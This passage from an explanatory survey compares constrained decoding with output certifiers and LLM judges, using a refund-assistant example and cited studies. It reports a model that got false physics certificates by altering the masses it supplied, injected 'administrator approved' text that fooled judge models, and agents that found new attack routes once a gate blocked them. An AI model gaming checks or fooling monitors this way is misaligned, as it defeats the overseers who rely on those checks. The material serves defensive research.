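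The argument does apply to properties that a program can check but a decoder can't enforce by masking tokens, such as whether an assignment satisfies a formula the model has just written. It is less helpful for rule 5 of the refund example, because no program can determine from a refund record whether the kettle was defective. A certifier for that rule needs evidence from outside the record, and someone has to judge it.

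### Certificates with named assumptions

Koomullil's certificates state what they take on trust. Each one is a record in the proof language Lean. It is valid if Lean accepts the proofs it contains and an audit finds that they rest only on declared assumptions. The audit is necessary because Lean lets an author write `sorry` in place of a missing proof. The assumptions are of four kinds:

- the three basic axioms of Lean
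- theorems of ordinary mathematics that Lean's library doesn't yet contain in a suitable form
- assumptions from cryptography, for example that nobody can find two files with the same digital fingerprint
- judgments by language models or human experts

Koomullil expects the mathematical and cryptographic assumptions to disappear as the libraries grow, but the judgments will remain. The system relies on five: whether a paraphrase keeps a sentence's meaning, whether a source supports or contradicts a claim, whether a list of claims covers the whole answer, how likely a reasoning step is to be right, and whether repeated samples are independent. The operator is supposed to keep test results that show how reliable each judgment is.

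One type of certificate covers answers based on documents. A language model splits the answer into claims and gives each a weight. A second model judges whether the documents support or contradict each claim. The certifier passes the answer if supported claims make up enough of the total weight and contradicted claims make up a small enough share.

In one of Koomullil's invented examples, an assistant recommends a blood thinner to a patient with weak kidneys. The documents support 92 percent of the answer by weight. The other 8 percent is the claim that the patient's kidney function, 22 millilitres per minute, is within the drug's permitted range, but the label requires at least 25. Koomullil's certifier blocks the answer because its limit for contradicted claims is 5 percent, whereas a certifier that measured only support might pass it.

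Lean verifies that no answer passes with more contradicted weight than the limit. The proof is short because the rule for passing an answer already contains that limit. The proof doesn't show that the second model read the label correctly, that the label is right, or that the list of claims is complete.

### Two tests of the certificates

Koomullil tested this certifier on HotpotQA, a public set of questions whose answers combine facts from several passages. In each of 264 answers, one claim had been altered to contradict the passages. The certifier blocked all 264 but also blocked 6.4 percent of 203 unaltered answers.

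A simpler judge that looked only for contradictions did nearly as well, catching 97.7 percent of the altered answers and wrongly blocking 4.4 percent of the good ones. The full certifier caught 6 more altered answers and wrongly blocked 4 more good ones, so most of its success came from the language model that judged contradictions.

That model was GPT-5, which was also one of the three models used to decide which alterations counted as contradictions. The three models rejected 36 of 300 candidates, which may have included cases that GPT-5 would have missed. The false-block rate also depended heavily on the settings. It was 22.7 percent at the threshold Koomullil originally registered. When GPT-5 compared each claim with one passage at a time, the rate was 35.0 percent even at the better threshold, because many correct claims combine facts from two passages.

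Another test used an agent that manages files. Before each action, the certifier checked rules about the file's location, owner and age, and the number of deletions so far. Koomullil inserted 18 unsafe actions directly into the agent's runs because the agent, also GPT-5, had refused more than 95 percent of hidden instructions. The certifier blocked 12 of the 18, while a deny-list of forbidden patterns blocked 5. Neither blocked any of six legitimate deletions.

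The six actions that passed broke none of the certifier's rules. Five were deletions in a task that allowed five. The test had counted them as unsafe because they led up to a sixth, which the certifier blocked. The other action moved a recent file, and the rules for that task set no minimum age for moving files.

The Lean proof for this certifier uses no axioms, and it was correct for every action. Koomullil acknowledges that such a proof shows only that the software computed a property correctly, not that "the property is the right one". A more complete set of rules would have closed the gap, as it would for a decoder.

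### Why the model must not supply the facts

A certifier can also go wrong when its rule is correct but the model supplies the numbers the rule is applied to. *Structural Certification for Reliable Physical Design with Language Models* (Vyas and Stoev, 2026) examines this with software that checks a language model's proposed designs against equations from physics and returns "certified", "impossible" or "unknown" for each.

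One task concerned a pair of stars or black holes with masses of 36 and 29 times that of the sun. The model had to verify that their chirp mass, a quantity that astronomers infer from gravitational waves, was 50 solar masses. The formula is

$$M_c = \left(\frac{m_1^3\, m_2^3}{m_1 + m_2}\right)^{1/5},$$

which gives 28.1 for these masses, so the software should have refused. In one version, the model submitted the two masses along with the claimed result. It could get a certificate by changing the masses, since two objects of about 57.4 solar masses each really do have a chirp mass of 50. The arithmetic was right, but the certificate was for a different pair of objects. In 15 trials on three such tasks, the model obtained a false certificate 10 times.

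Vyas and Stoev fixed this by having the software read the masses from the task and calculate the chirp mass itself, so the model could no longer change either. They found no false certificates in 80 trials with two models, including 15 in which they deliberately put a bug back into the surrounding software. This result follows from the design, so the trials mainly test whether the software implements the design correctly.

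Telling the model that it could answer "impossible" was less effective. On 25 impossible tasks, the model working without the physics software produced 7 designs that the software would have accepted in a later check. Allowing the model to refuse reduced this to 2, but it also refused 4 possible tasks.

The same weakness could arise in the shop. If the refund record contained a field for the price paid, the model could write `"price_paid": 100` for the 60-dollar kettle, and a certifier that compared the refund amount with that field would approve a refund of 80 dollars. The certifier has to look up the order itself, using the order number from the customer's request, because the model could cite a more expensive order.

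Even a properly derived certificate covers only the equations in the software. Vyas and Stoev note that a drug formulation can satisfy the standard theory of how particles clump and still fail in the laboratory, because the theory leaves out some forces.

### The trade-off between misses and false blocks

For many rules, the certifier must rely on a fallible judge, which may be a language model or a person. The judge typically scores each output, and the operator chooses a threshold above which the certifier blocks it. Lowering the threshold lets fewer violations through but blocks more acceptable outputs.

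Suppose the shop asks customers for a photo of the defective item. Past cases show how often each kind of photo accompanies valid and invalid claims:

| What the photo shows | Valid claims | Invalid claims |
|---|---|---|
| Clear damage | 70% | 10% |
| Something unclear | 25% | 30% |
| No damage | 5% | 60% |

If the certifier blocks refunds only when the photo shows no damage, it misses 40 percent of invalid claims and wrongly blocks 5 percent of valid ones. If it also blocks the unclear photos, it misses 10 percent of invalid claims but wrongly blocks 30 percent of valid ones. If it instead blocks a random half of the unclear photos, it misses 25 percent and wrongly blocks 17.5 percent.

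These rules lie on the best possible tradeoff curve between misses and false blocks for this evidence. To stay on it, the certifier has to block types of photo in order, starting with the type that is most over-represented among invalid claims relative to valid ones. The ratio of the two frequencies is 12 for photos showing no damage, 1.2 for unclear photos and about 0.14 for photos showing clear damage. A rule that blocked only unclear photos would be much worse, with 70 percent misses and 25 percent false blocks.

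Ray applies the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, to show that no rule using the same information can do better than this curve. A larger model or a vote among several models may get closer to the curve but can't do better than it. The same limit would apply if the shop built the judge into a decoder, because the limit depends on the information available, not on where the software uses it.

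Better information can improve the curve. With a technician's report, a judge might identify nearly all invalid claims while blocking few valid ones. Ray shows that extra information never makes the best achievable curve worse, although a particular judge may use it badly.

### Choosing a threshold by conformal calibration

The shop's table assumed the error rates were known, but in practice an operator has only a limited number of past cases. Conformal calibration uses these cases to choose a threshold that limits the average error rate, even if nobody knows how the scores are distributed.

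*CARE* (2026), which uses the method to check medical summaries, states the general rule. For a limit α on misses and *n* past violations, the operator chooses a threshold that satisfies

$$\frac{\text{misses among the } n \text{ examples} + 1}{n + 1} \le \alpha.$$

The extra 1 allows for the possibility that the next violation gets through.

Suppose the shop has 19 past claims that it knows were invalid and wants to miss at most 10 percent of future ones. A judge gives each claim a suspicion score between 0 and 1. The three lowest scores among the 19 are 0.12, 0.31 and 0.36. The rule permits one miss among the 19, because (1 + 1)/20 is exactly 10 percent. The shop therefore sets the threshold at 0.31 and blocks every claim that scores 0.31 or higher.

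This works because the next invalid claim, if it is no different in kind from the 19 old ones, is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when all the scores are ranked together. It gets through only if it scores below 0.31, which would make its score the lowest or second-lowest of the 20. The probability of that is 2 in 20, or 10 percent.

The guarantee doesn't cover false blocks. If 40 percent of valid claims also score at least 0.31, the shop will hold up 40 percent of its valid refunds. The guarantee also requires enough examples of violations. With 19, the lowest limit the shop can meet without blocking everything is 1 in 20, or 5 percent. A limit of 1 percent would require at least 99.

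Ray tested 23 judges on 97 ordinary requests and 35 attacks, using half of the attacks at a time for calibration. With a 5 percent limit on missed attacks, this was too few for any judge, so all 23 had to block everything. With a 10 percent limit, a judge based on the model Gemma-2-9B missed 1 percent of attacks but blocked 78 percent of ordinary requests. The judges saw only short instructions without context, so they might do better in a real system.

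Long runs of actions require even more data. To keep the chance of any violation in a run of 20 actions below 5 percent, one of Ray's methods divides the 5 percent equally among the actions. This limits the miss rate for each action to 0.25 percent, which requires at least 399 past violations. Calibrating on whole runs avoids this division, but the past runs then have to be representative of future ones.

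The 10 percent in the shop's example is also an average over all the sets of 19 claims the shop might have collected. A particular set may contain unusually obvious frauds, which would make the threshold too high. If claims are independent, the true miss rate has about a 1 in 12 chance of being above 20 percent. More examples reduce this variation. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) uses 300 calibration cases to decide when a model should submit an answer. With a target of 6.5 percent, at most 18 wrong answers among them may pass, and the expected error rate is at most 19/301, or about 6.3 percent. But the rate in any particular test can exceed the target.

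### Which error rate the guarantee limits

The miss rate is the share of violations that get through. An operator may care more about how many of the accepted outputs are wrong, which also depends on how often the generator errs. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, calculates how many outputs a certifier must withhold to reach a target for that share. If a fraction μ of all outputs are wrong and the target is α, the certifier has to withhold at least

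$$\frac{\mu - \alpha}{1 - \alpha}.$$

One model in Kotte's tests had an error rate of 24 percent when it extracted names from news text. To reduce the error rate among released outputs to 10 percent, a certifier would have to withhold at least 15.6 percent of all outputs. If each output is either right or wrong, 240 of every 1,000 are wrong. A perfect judge could withhold 156 of those, leaving 84 errors among 844 outputs, just under 10 percent. A real judge would also withhold some correct outputs, so it would have to withhold more in total. With the same target, only a better generator would lower the minimum.

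A low average violation rate can also hide a high rate in a dangerous kind of output. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) examined tool calls whose fields an attacker might change. Changing an account number can send money to a thief, while changing a sentence in an email may do little harm. Fields that specify a recipient or account made up about 12 percent of the fields tested. If a certifier limits violations to 1 percent of all fields and they all fall in this group, about 8 percent of the group could be wrong.

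In one test, a certifier with an overall limit of 10 percent let through violations in only 2.9 percent of fields, but these included every attacked recipient or account field. Rahman and colleagues therefore calibrate a separate threshold for each kind of field, but some kinds again have too few examples. Passwords and other credentials appeared at most 22 times in a calibration set, so the lowest limit available for them was above 4 percent. For such rare fields, the method combines several high-risk kinds into one group, so the limit holds only on average across that group.

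### When past cases stop being representative

Conformal calibration assumes exchangeability, which means that past and future data are statistically interchangeable. The assumption fails if the shop starts selling a new product whose defects look different in photos. When Kotte calibrated thresholds on one dataset and used them on another, the error rate exceeded the target in 14 of 16 cases.

Attackers can break the assumption deliberately. Ray took attacks and added a short text claiming that an administrator had already approved the action. With the threshold held fixed, this raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges. An operator can allow for such attacks by calibrating to a stricter limit, but only with a reliable upper bound on how much any attack could raise the miss rate, which testing a few attacks doesn't provide.

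An agent may also respond to being blocked by the certifier by trying something else. Ray ran the same 389 tasks with and without a gate. One gate stopped 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but 5 others succeeded only with the gate. With a more lenient gate, 29 attacks stopped succeeding and 22 new ones succeeded. Error rates measured without a gate therefore don't show how safe the agent will be with one.

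Some methods keep adjusting the threshold as errors are discovered. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses one that limits the long-run average risk without assuming anything about how cases are distributed. But limiting the long-run average doesn't prevent a serious error early on. The method also can't adjust to an error until someone discovers it, and the shop may not learn for weeks that it refunded a working kettle.

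In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) bound a judge's error rate without needing a separate set of labelled cases. They fine-tune an existing safety model and compress the changes into as few bits as possible. The bound combines the judge's errors on its training examples with a penalty for the length of this compressed description, because a judge with a short description can memorise little about those examples.

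This bound, too, holds only while the generator's weights, its decoding procedure, its system prompt and the distribution of prompts all stay the same. If the shop added a mask to its refund model, it would change the decoding procedure, and under Lamb and colleagues' method it would have to recompute the bound for the judge.

### Limits that certifiers share with decoders

A certifier with the wrong specification fails just as a decoder does, as the file-management test showed. The theorem that no exact guard exists for an undecidable policy also applies to certifiers. Even where an exact check exists in principle, it may take too long to run. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves, under a cryptographic assumption, that some models can produce harmful outputs that no efficient filter can distinguish from safe ones.

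Missing or incorrect facts also cause errors in both masks and certifiers. If the shop's database lists too high a price for the kettle, a mask and a certifier that both use the database will allow the same excessive refund.

In one of Ray's experiments, a judge needed both the relevant fact and the ability to use it. The experiment used 123 pairs of tool calls with identical actions and identically worded instructions. In one call, the instruction came from the user, who may give orders, and in the other it came from a document the agent had read, which carries no authority. A judge that sees only the action can do no better than chance at picking out the unauthorised call. When Ray also supplied the source of the instruction, a judge based on a model with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorised call the higher score in about 94 percent of pairs. A judge based on a 3-billion-parameter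 model did so in only 12 percent and scored both calls the same in the rest. The smallest model never distinguished them.

### What a certifier has that a decoder lacks

A certifier sees the whole output, so it can judge an early part in light of a later one. In Koomullil's example, a medical answer contains five claims, of which the second recommends a drug and the fourth states that an allergy check found no problem. The evidence contradicts the allergy claim, so the certifier removes both that claim and the recommendation that depended on it. A left-to-right decoder would have had to accept or reject the recommendation before the model had written anything about allergies. Requiring the model to write the allergy check first would help, but only if the developer had foreseen the dependency.

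The certifier also needs rules for such dependencies. In Koomullil's example, the shortened answer still contains the dosing frequency for the drug it no longer recommends, because no rule connected those two claims.

An external certifier can also use evidence that arrives after the model has written its output. If the technician examines the kettle two days after the model writes the refund record, the certifier can check the record against the technician's report before the shop pays. The shop could instead wait for the report before running the model, and then a decoder could use it too. But some evidence can't exist before the output does, because nobody can simulate a circuit, test a program or measure a new drug formulation until the model has produced it.

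A certifier can also be independent of the generator. The shop's bank can run a certifier that other people wrote and that uses the bank's own records, so a bug in the shop's decoder need not affect it. An auditor can repeat a deterministic check later and get the same verdict. Rerunning the model is a much weaker test, because a model that chooses among eight equally likely outputs has a seven in eight chance of giving a different one the second time. An auditor can recheck one of Koomullil's certificates with just the certificate, Lean and a standard program for computing digital fingerprints, without the model or its prompts.

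Running the certifier as a separate program doesn't by itself make it independent. The physics software was separate from the language model, but the model supplied the masses, so wrong masses could still lead to a wrong result. Two judges can also miss the same errors. Suppose each misses 10 percent of invalid claims, and the shop blocks a refund if either rejects the claim. If their errors are independent, only 1 percent of invalid claims get past both, but if they miss exactly the same claims, 10 percent do. A shop that uses the same language model to write and judge its refund decisions risks this kind of overlap.

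## How should checks be divided between decoder and certifier?

A decoder is the right place for a rule that developers can write down exactly and whose facts are available before the model writes. A certifier is the right place for a rule that depends on evidence, or on facts that may change before anyone uses the output. Some rules belong in both. For the refund assistant, this gives the following division:

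| Rule | Enforced by | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Valid format | Decoder | The valid records form a short list. The payment software parses each record anyway, so it would notice a faulty one. |
| 2. At most 100 dollars | Decoder | The limit is fixed and needs no outside facts. |
| 3. At most the price paid | Both | The software can look up the price before generation, but it might look up the wrong order. |
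| 4. At most 200 dollars a day | Both | The total may change before the payment, so the payment service must have the last word. |
| 5. The item was defective | Certifier | The evidence is outside the record, and someone has to judge it. |

For rule 3, the mask would be enough if the shop could be sure that the mask used the right order. The payment service already has the order records, so it can repeat the comparison with almost no extra work. For rule 5, the decoder can exclude "approve" until a technician's report is on file, but the certifier still has to determine whether the report describes a real defect.

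Masking amounts can produce a wrong refund that the rules allow. Suppose the model is about to refund the full 60 dollars for the kettle, but the customer has only 50 dollars of today's allowance left. If the model writes numbers one digit at a time, the mask allows a 6, because 6 dollars is a valid refund. It then blocks the 0, so the model can only close the record, and the customer gets 6 dollars. Without a mask, a certifier would have rejected the 60-dollar refund, and an employee could then have paid 50.

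The shop can avoid this by having ordinary software calculate the amount, so that the model only decides whether to approve. *Metamodel-Guided Model Generation with Layered Constraints* (Ma, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does the same when designing software components for cars. If a task requires a function to run every 10 milliseconds, a program inserts that number instead of having the model generate it.

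### A task that needs no certifier

Suppose the assistant also chooses the closing line of each email by outputting the label "warm", "neutral" or "brief", and the shop has approved all three lines for every customer. The specification lists these three labels and matches the permissible set exactly, the mask is trivial, and no outside facts matter. The email program looks up the line by its label, so it would detect any other text and could use the neutral line instead, and a separate certifier would never find a violation.

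Now suppose the labels are "kitchen", "garden" and "electronics", and they determine which department receives a complaint. The decoder still restricts every output to one of the three labels. But only one label is right for each complaint, so the decoder no longer guarantees a permissible output.

### One thousand requests

An invented example shows what the decoder and certifier each contribute. For 1,000 requests, a model without constraints produces 850 permissible outputs, 60 malformed ones, and 90 that are well formed but forbidden. Adding an exact mask to the decoder turns 50 of the malformed outputs into permissible ones and the other 10 into forbidden ones, and leaves the well-formed outputs unchanged. The certifier rejects all malformed outputs, misses 5 percent of forbidden ones, and wrongly blocks 2 percent of permissible ones.

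| Setup | Permissible outputs delivered | Forbidden outputs released | Outputs stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder alone | 900 | 100 | 0 |
| Certifier alone | 833 | 4.5 | 162.5 |
| Both | 882 | 5 | 113 |

(The fractions are averages. For the certifier alone, 5 percent of 90 is 4.5, and 98 percent of 850 is 833.)

Adding the certifier to the decoder stops 95 of the 100 forbidden outputs but also blocks 18 permissible ones. Adding the decoder to the certifier delivers 49 more permissible outputs and leaves about 50 fewer for an employee to handle. It also lets slightly more forbidden outputs through, because some outputs that the certifier would have rejected as malformed are now well formed. In this example, the certifier provides nearly all of the safety, and the decoder mainly increases the amount of useful work.

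The decoder's contribution depends on how many malformed outputs it turns into permissible ones. On OrderBench, the restaurant benchmark, enforcing the schema for Llama added only about one correct record for every seven that had broken the schema. At that rate, about 8 of the 60 malformed outputs would become permissible and 52 would become forbidden. The decoder and certifier together would then deliver 841 permissible outputs and release 7.1 forbidden ones, which is hardly better than the certifier alone.

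The calculation also assumes that the certifier is equally likely to detect every forbidden output. Outputs that a mask has forced to fit the constraints may look more plausible than the model's other mistakes. If the certifier missed half of the 10 forbidden outputs that the decoder created, the combined system would release 9.5 forbidden outputs instead of 5.

### When both use the same specification

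The certifier in this example must have information that the decoder lacks. All 100 forbidden outputs meet the decoder's specification, so a certifier that applied the same specification to the same facts would pass them all.

A fuller specification helps only with the rules it adds. Suppose the certifier has a fuller specification, but 40 of the 100 forbidden outputs break a rule that nobody wrote down, such as a ban on refunds for clearance items. The certifier passes those 40 and misses 5 percent of the other 60, so it releases 43 forbidden outputs.

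The position of a check matters little by itself, as research on reinforcement learning shows. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to earn rewards. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a shield, which is software that keeps such an agent from breaking safety rules. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses, as a mask does. A post-posed shield checks the agent's choice and replaces it if it is unsafe.

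One of their examples is a 100-litre water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. While the valve is open, up to 2 litres flow in per second, and there may be no outflow. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres and bring the tank to its limit. Like a viability test, the shield has to anticipate violations before they become unavoidable.

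Alshiekh and colleagues construct both kinds of shield in almost the same way:

1. They describe the safety rules and the possible behaviour of the environment as two automata.
2. They combine these into a game in which the environment tries to force a violation.
3. They calculate the states from which the agent can stay safe whatever the environment does.
4. The preemptive shield lists every action that is sure to lead to such a state. The post-posed shield passes the agent's choice if it is such an action and otherwise substitutes one that is.

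According to *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022), building a post-posed shield takes no more information than building a preemptive one. Both therefore prevent the same violations and have the same gaps. Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues warn in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that a shield gives no protection where its model of the environment wrongly treats a state as harmless. A shield also can't ensure that a camera system recognises an obstacle.

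The shield's position does affect how well the agent performs. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023), agents trained with a shield did better than agents given one only after training. The first group learned a strategy that suited the shield, while the second sometimes relied on unsafe actions that the shield had to replace. However, a post-posed shield has the practical advantage of working with an agent that has already finished learning, much as a certifier works with a commercial model whose probabilities the shop can't change.

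### Layers that check different things

Ma and colleagues combine a decoder with later checks that use more information. Their main application is AUTOSAR, a standard for describing software components in cars. One task calls for a timing event that starts a certain function every 10 milliseconds. The output could be wrong in several ways:

- If the event has no name, it violates the schema, and the decoder can prevent this.
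- If the event refers to a function that doesn't exist, a check of the finished file can find the broken reference.
- If the event has a period of 20 milliseconds, the file may be valid in every respect, and only a comparison with the original task reveals the error.

The last comparison has to use the task itself, not a plan the model wrote, because the plan could contain the same wrong period. A repair can also satisfy the general rules by deleting the event, which removes the broken reference, but then the function never runs.

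To test the decoder, Ma and colleagues gave the open model Qwen3.5-9B 20 AUTOSAR tasks, three times each. When the schema was only in the prompt, 45 of 60 outputs had the required structure, compared with all 60 under constrained decoding. The constraints changed the model's preferred token at fewer than 1 percent of the steps. All 15 failures came from the same five tasks, each of which failed all three times, so the improvement is evidence from five cases rather than 15. With constraints, the outputs for those tasks also passed the later checks, but the schema already specified many of the required values, which left little for those checks to find.

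A different test shows why the later layers are needed. The researchers inserted faults into correct files, such as removing part of the path from a timing event to its function. A file with this fault still fitted the official AUTOSAR schema, but the reference check found the broken path. A language model then used the error reports to repair all 100 files within one round.

The later checks made a larger difference in another domain, where a model had to decide which country's courts could hear a case. GPT-5.6 Luna, a commercial model from OpenAI, answered 60 invented cases three times under each setup. An answer counted as a success if it passed the formal checks and agreed with a reference judgment on four points, including the conclusion:

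| Setup | Successful answers |
|---|---|
| Case facts only | 40.6% |
| With relevant legal provisions | 53.3% |
| Also with an enforced schema | 56.1% |
| Also with checks across fields and one correction | 79.4% |

The schema's gain of 2.8 points could be due to chance. The schema had little to correct, since 178 of 180 answers already had a valid structure without it. The later checks compared fields with one another. In one case, two parties in Italy had agreed to use Swedish courts, but one of them sued in Italy. The model correctly concluded that the Italian court should decline the case but gave the wrong legal category as the main ground. The schema accepted both entries because each was on its permitted list. A later check flagged the mismatch between them, and the model corrected the category.

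A more detailed schema could have ruled out that combination during generation, so not every rule in the later layer was needed there. Ma and colleagues say that the division depends on what each tool can express and what information exists at the time. Their checks had limits. Of 62 corrections, 40 made a wrong answer right and 3 made a right answer wrong. Legal experts found that one answer had passed even though it confused a country's courts with a city's. The researchers had developed the legal library on the same 60 cases, so results may be worse on new ones. They also acknowledge that some specifications were used for both generation and acceptance, so an error in one could go unnoticed.

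A certifier that reports the exact violations it finds can also increase the number of usable outputs. When GPT-5.6 Luna chose settings for routes on fixed railway layouts, such as which sensors each route depends on, 23 of 72 attempts succeeded at first. Asking the model to review its own work raised this to 29. A repair process that reported the exact violations, and accepted only changes that broke nothing else, raised it to 51.

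### Constraining the certifier's own output

If the certifier is a language model, it has to write its verdict in a form that other software can read, so it can benefit from constrained decoding too. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a benchmark published in October 2026. Each scenario describes one action, such as a refund, in four situations. The evidence shows that the person had permission in two of them and lacked it in the other two, so a reviewing model that always approves or always refuses gets half of them wrong.

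Qwen3.5-9B reviewed 80 lawful and 80 forbidden requests. It had to return its decision in JSON, together with the policy's requirements and the supporting evidence. The software carried out an action only if it received a readable approval. When the format was only described in the prompt, the software carried out 10 of the lawful requests and none of the forbidden ones.

Jing and colleagues' reviewer model looked safe because it completed no forbidden requests, but 125 of its 160 decisions were unreadable, nearly all because of JSON errors. The software blocked 58 forbidden requests because it couldn't read the decisions, and the model correctly refused only 22. When the researchers kept the same prompt and enforced the schema, every decision was readable, and the model completed 71 lawful requests and still no forbidden ones.

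That result comes from a single run in which the model always chose the most probable token. Jing and colleagues repeated the test three times with some randomness:

| Model | Lawful requests completed, of 80 | Forbidden requests completed, of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, prompt only | 13, 10, 10 | 1, 1, 2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, schema enforced | 69, 68, 68 | 6, 0, 3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, prompt only | 48, 45, 51 | 1, 1, 0 |
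| Qwen3.5-27B, schema enforced | 75, 75, 74 | 0, 0, 0 |

The large gain in approvals of lawful requests appeared in all three runs, but in two of them the smaller model also approved more forbidden requests. Some of its bad judgments had gone unnoticed before because its output was unreadable. Enforcing the schema made the model usable as a certifier, but not reliable. In the original run, for example, it refused a legitimate 75-dollar refund requested by an employee with authority to refund up to 100 dollars. It had approved the same refund when it only had to give a one-word decision.

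A second reviewer can correct errors of this kind, but it also makes its own. On 1,215 requests from public access-control examples, Qwen3.5-27B with reasoning on approved 757 of 767 lawful requests and wrongly approved 1 of 448 forbidden ones. Jing and colleagues calculated that also requiring approval from OpenAI's GPT-OSS Safeguard would eliminate the one wrongful approval, along with 171 lawful ones. The second reviewer is therefore worthwhile only if a wrongful approval is more than 171 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. By their formula, that ratio would rise to about 9,900 if only 1 percent of requests were forbidden, instead of the 37 percent in this test.

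### When a certifier is worth its cost

In *Position* (August 2026), Kong, Zhang and Liu propose three conditions under which developers should check a neural network's output with a conventional program instead of relying on learning alone. The rules must be strict and possible to write down, checking an answer must take little computation compared with finding one, and violations must have serious consequences. Under these conditions, they say, every output should have to pass the check before it reaches the user, and a reliable program should supply the answer when the network's answer fails.

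Their main example is Sudoku. The best neural network they discuss solves 89.5 percent of puzzles with fewer given digits than its training puzzles. A program can check a solution in less than a microsecond, while the network takes about 10 milliseconds to produce one. If a conventional solver handles the puzzles the network gets wrong, every released solution is correct. The network is unnecessary for ordinary Sudokus because a good solver takes only a few microseconds per puzzle. The approach is more useful where the network does something the solver can't, such as reading a puzzle from a photograph.

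The criterion needs an exception for rules that a decoder already enforces with an exact mask. Checking those rules again finds nothing, however serious a violation would be. Kong and colleagues make a similar exception for networks whose design guarantees a property, such as a softmax layer whose outputs always add up to one. The criterion fits best where a rule is easy to check but hard to mask, as with the logical formulas that Lin and colleagues studied.

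Refund rules 1 to 4 are strict and easy to check. Rule 5 is neither, since someone has to decide what counts as a defect and then examine the kettle. For such cases, Kong and colleagues recommend partial checks, starting with the easiest, and a safe standard answer if a check runs out of time. The shop could compare the amounts, then use a model to check a photo, and send only expensive or doubtful items to a technician.

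A small pilot, with 47 runs on five questions, supports starting with checks that take little compute. Afoud and Wu (2026), in *VReAct*, added checks to an agent that answers questions in several steps. Simple programmed checks, such as whether the answer appears in the retrieved text, led to eight of the nine corrections without further model calls.

Whether to add a certifier then depends partly on cost. In the example with 1,000 requests, adding one to the decoder prevents 95 forbidden outputs and wrongly blocks 18 permissible ones. Suppose a wrongful refund costs the shop 50 dollars and a wrongly blocked one costs 10 dollars in staff time. The certifier then saves 4,750 dollars and adds 180 dollars of staff work, a net benefit of 4.57 dollars per request before the cost of the check itself. An automatic photo check for a few cents is worth it, but a technician's examination for 15 dollars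 is not, unless the shop reserves it for the most suspicious claims.

If errors are cheap, even a certifier that is free to run can lose money. Suppose the model writes search tags for products. A wrong tag costs the shop 1 cent, and a wrongly blocked one costs 10 cents because an employee has to look at it. With the same error rates, the certifier saves 95 cents per 1,000 tags, but the tags it wrongly blocks cost $1.80.

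Strict safety rules can also reduce performance too much when some risk is acceptable. Koenighofer and colleagues simulated a delivery drone in gusty wind. A shield that allowed no risk of a crash sent the drone on a long detour around a building. The drone learned faster and earned more reward with shields that tolerated a 3 or 5 percent risk over the next 20 steps. Whether such a risk is acceptable depends on what the drone might hit.

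Delay is the other argument against a certifier, because an output has no effect until the certifier approves it. The shop can hold a refund for two days until a technician reports, but it can't hold a warning to unplug a sparking kettle that long. A program that suggests the next few words as someone types is useless if each suggestion arrives a second late. For urgent messages, the shop could limit the decoder to texts that people have approved in advance. It could pay small refunds at once and check a sample afterwards, as long as it can recover the money or afford to lose it.
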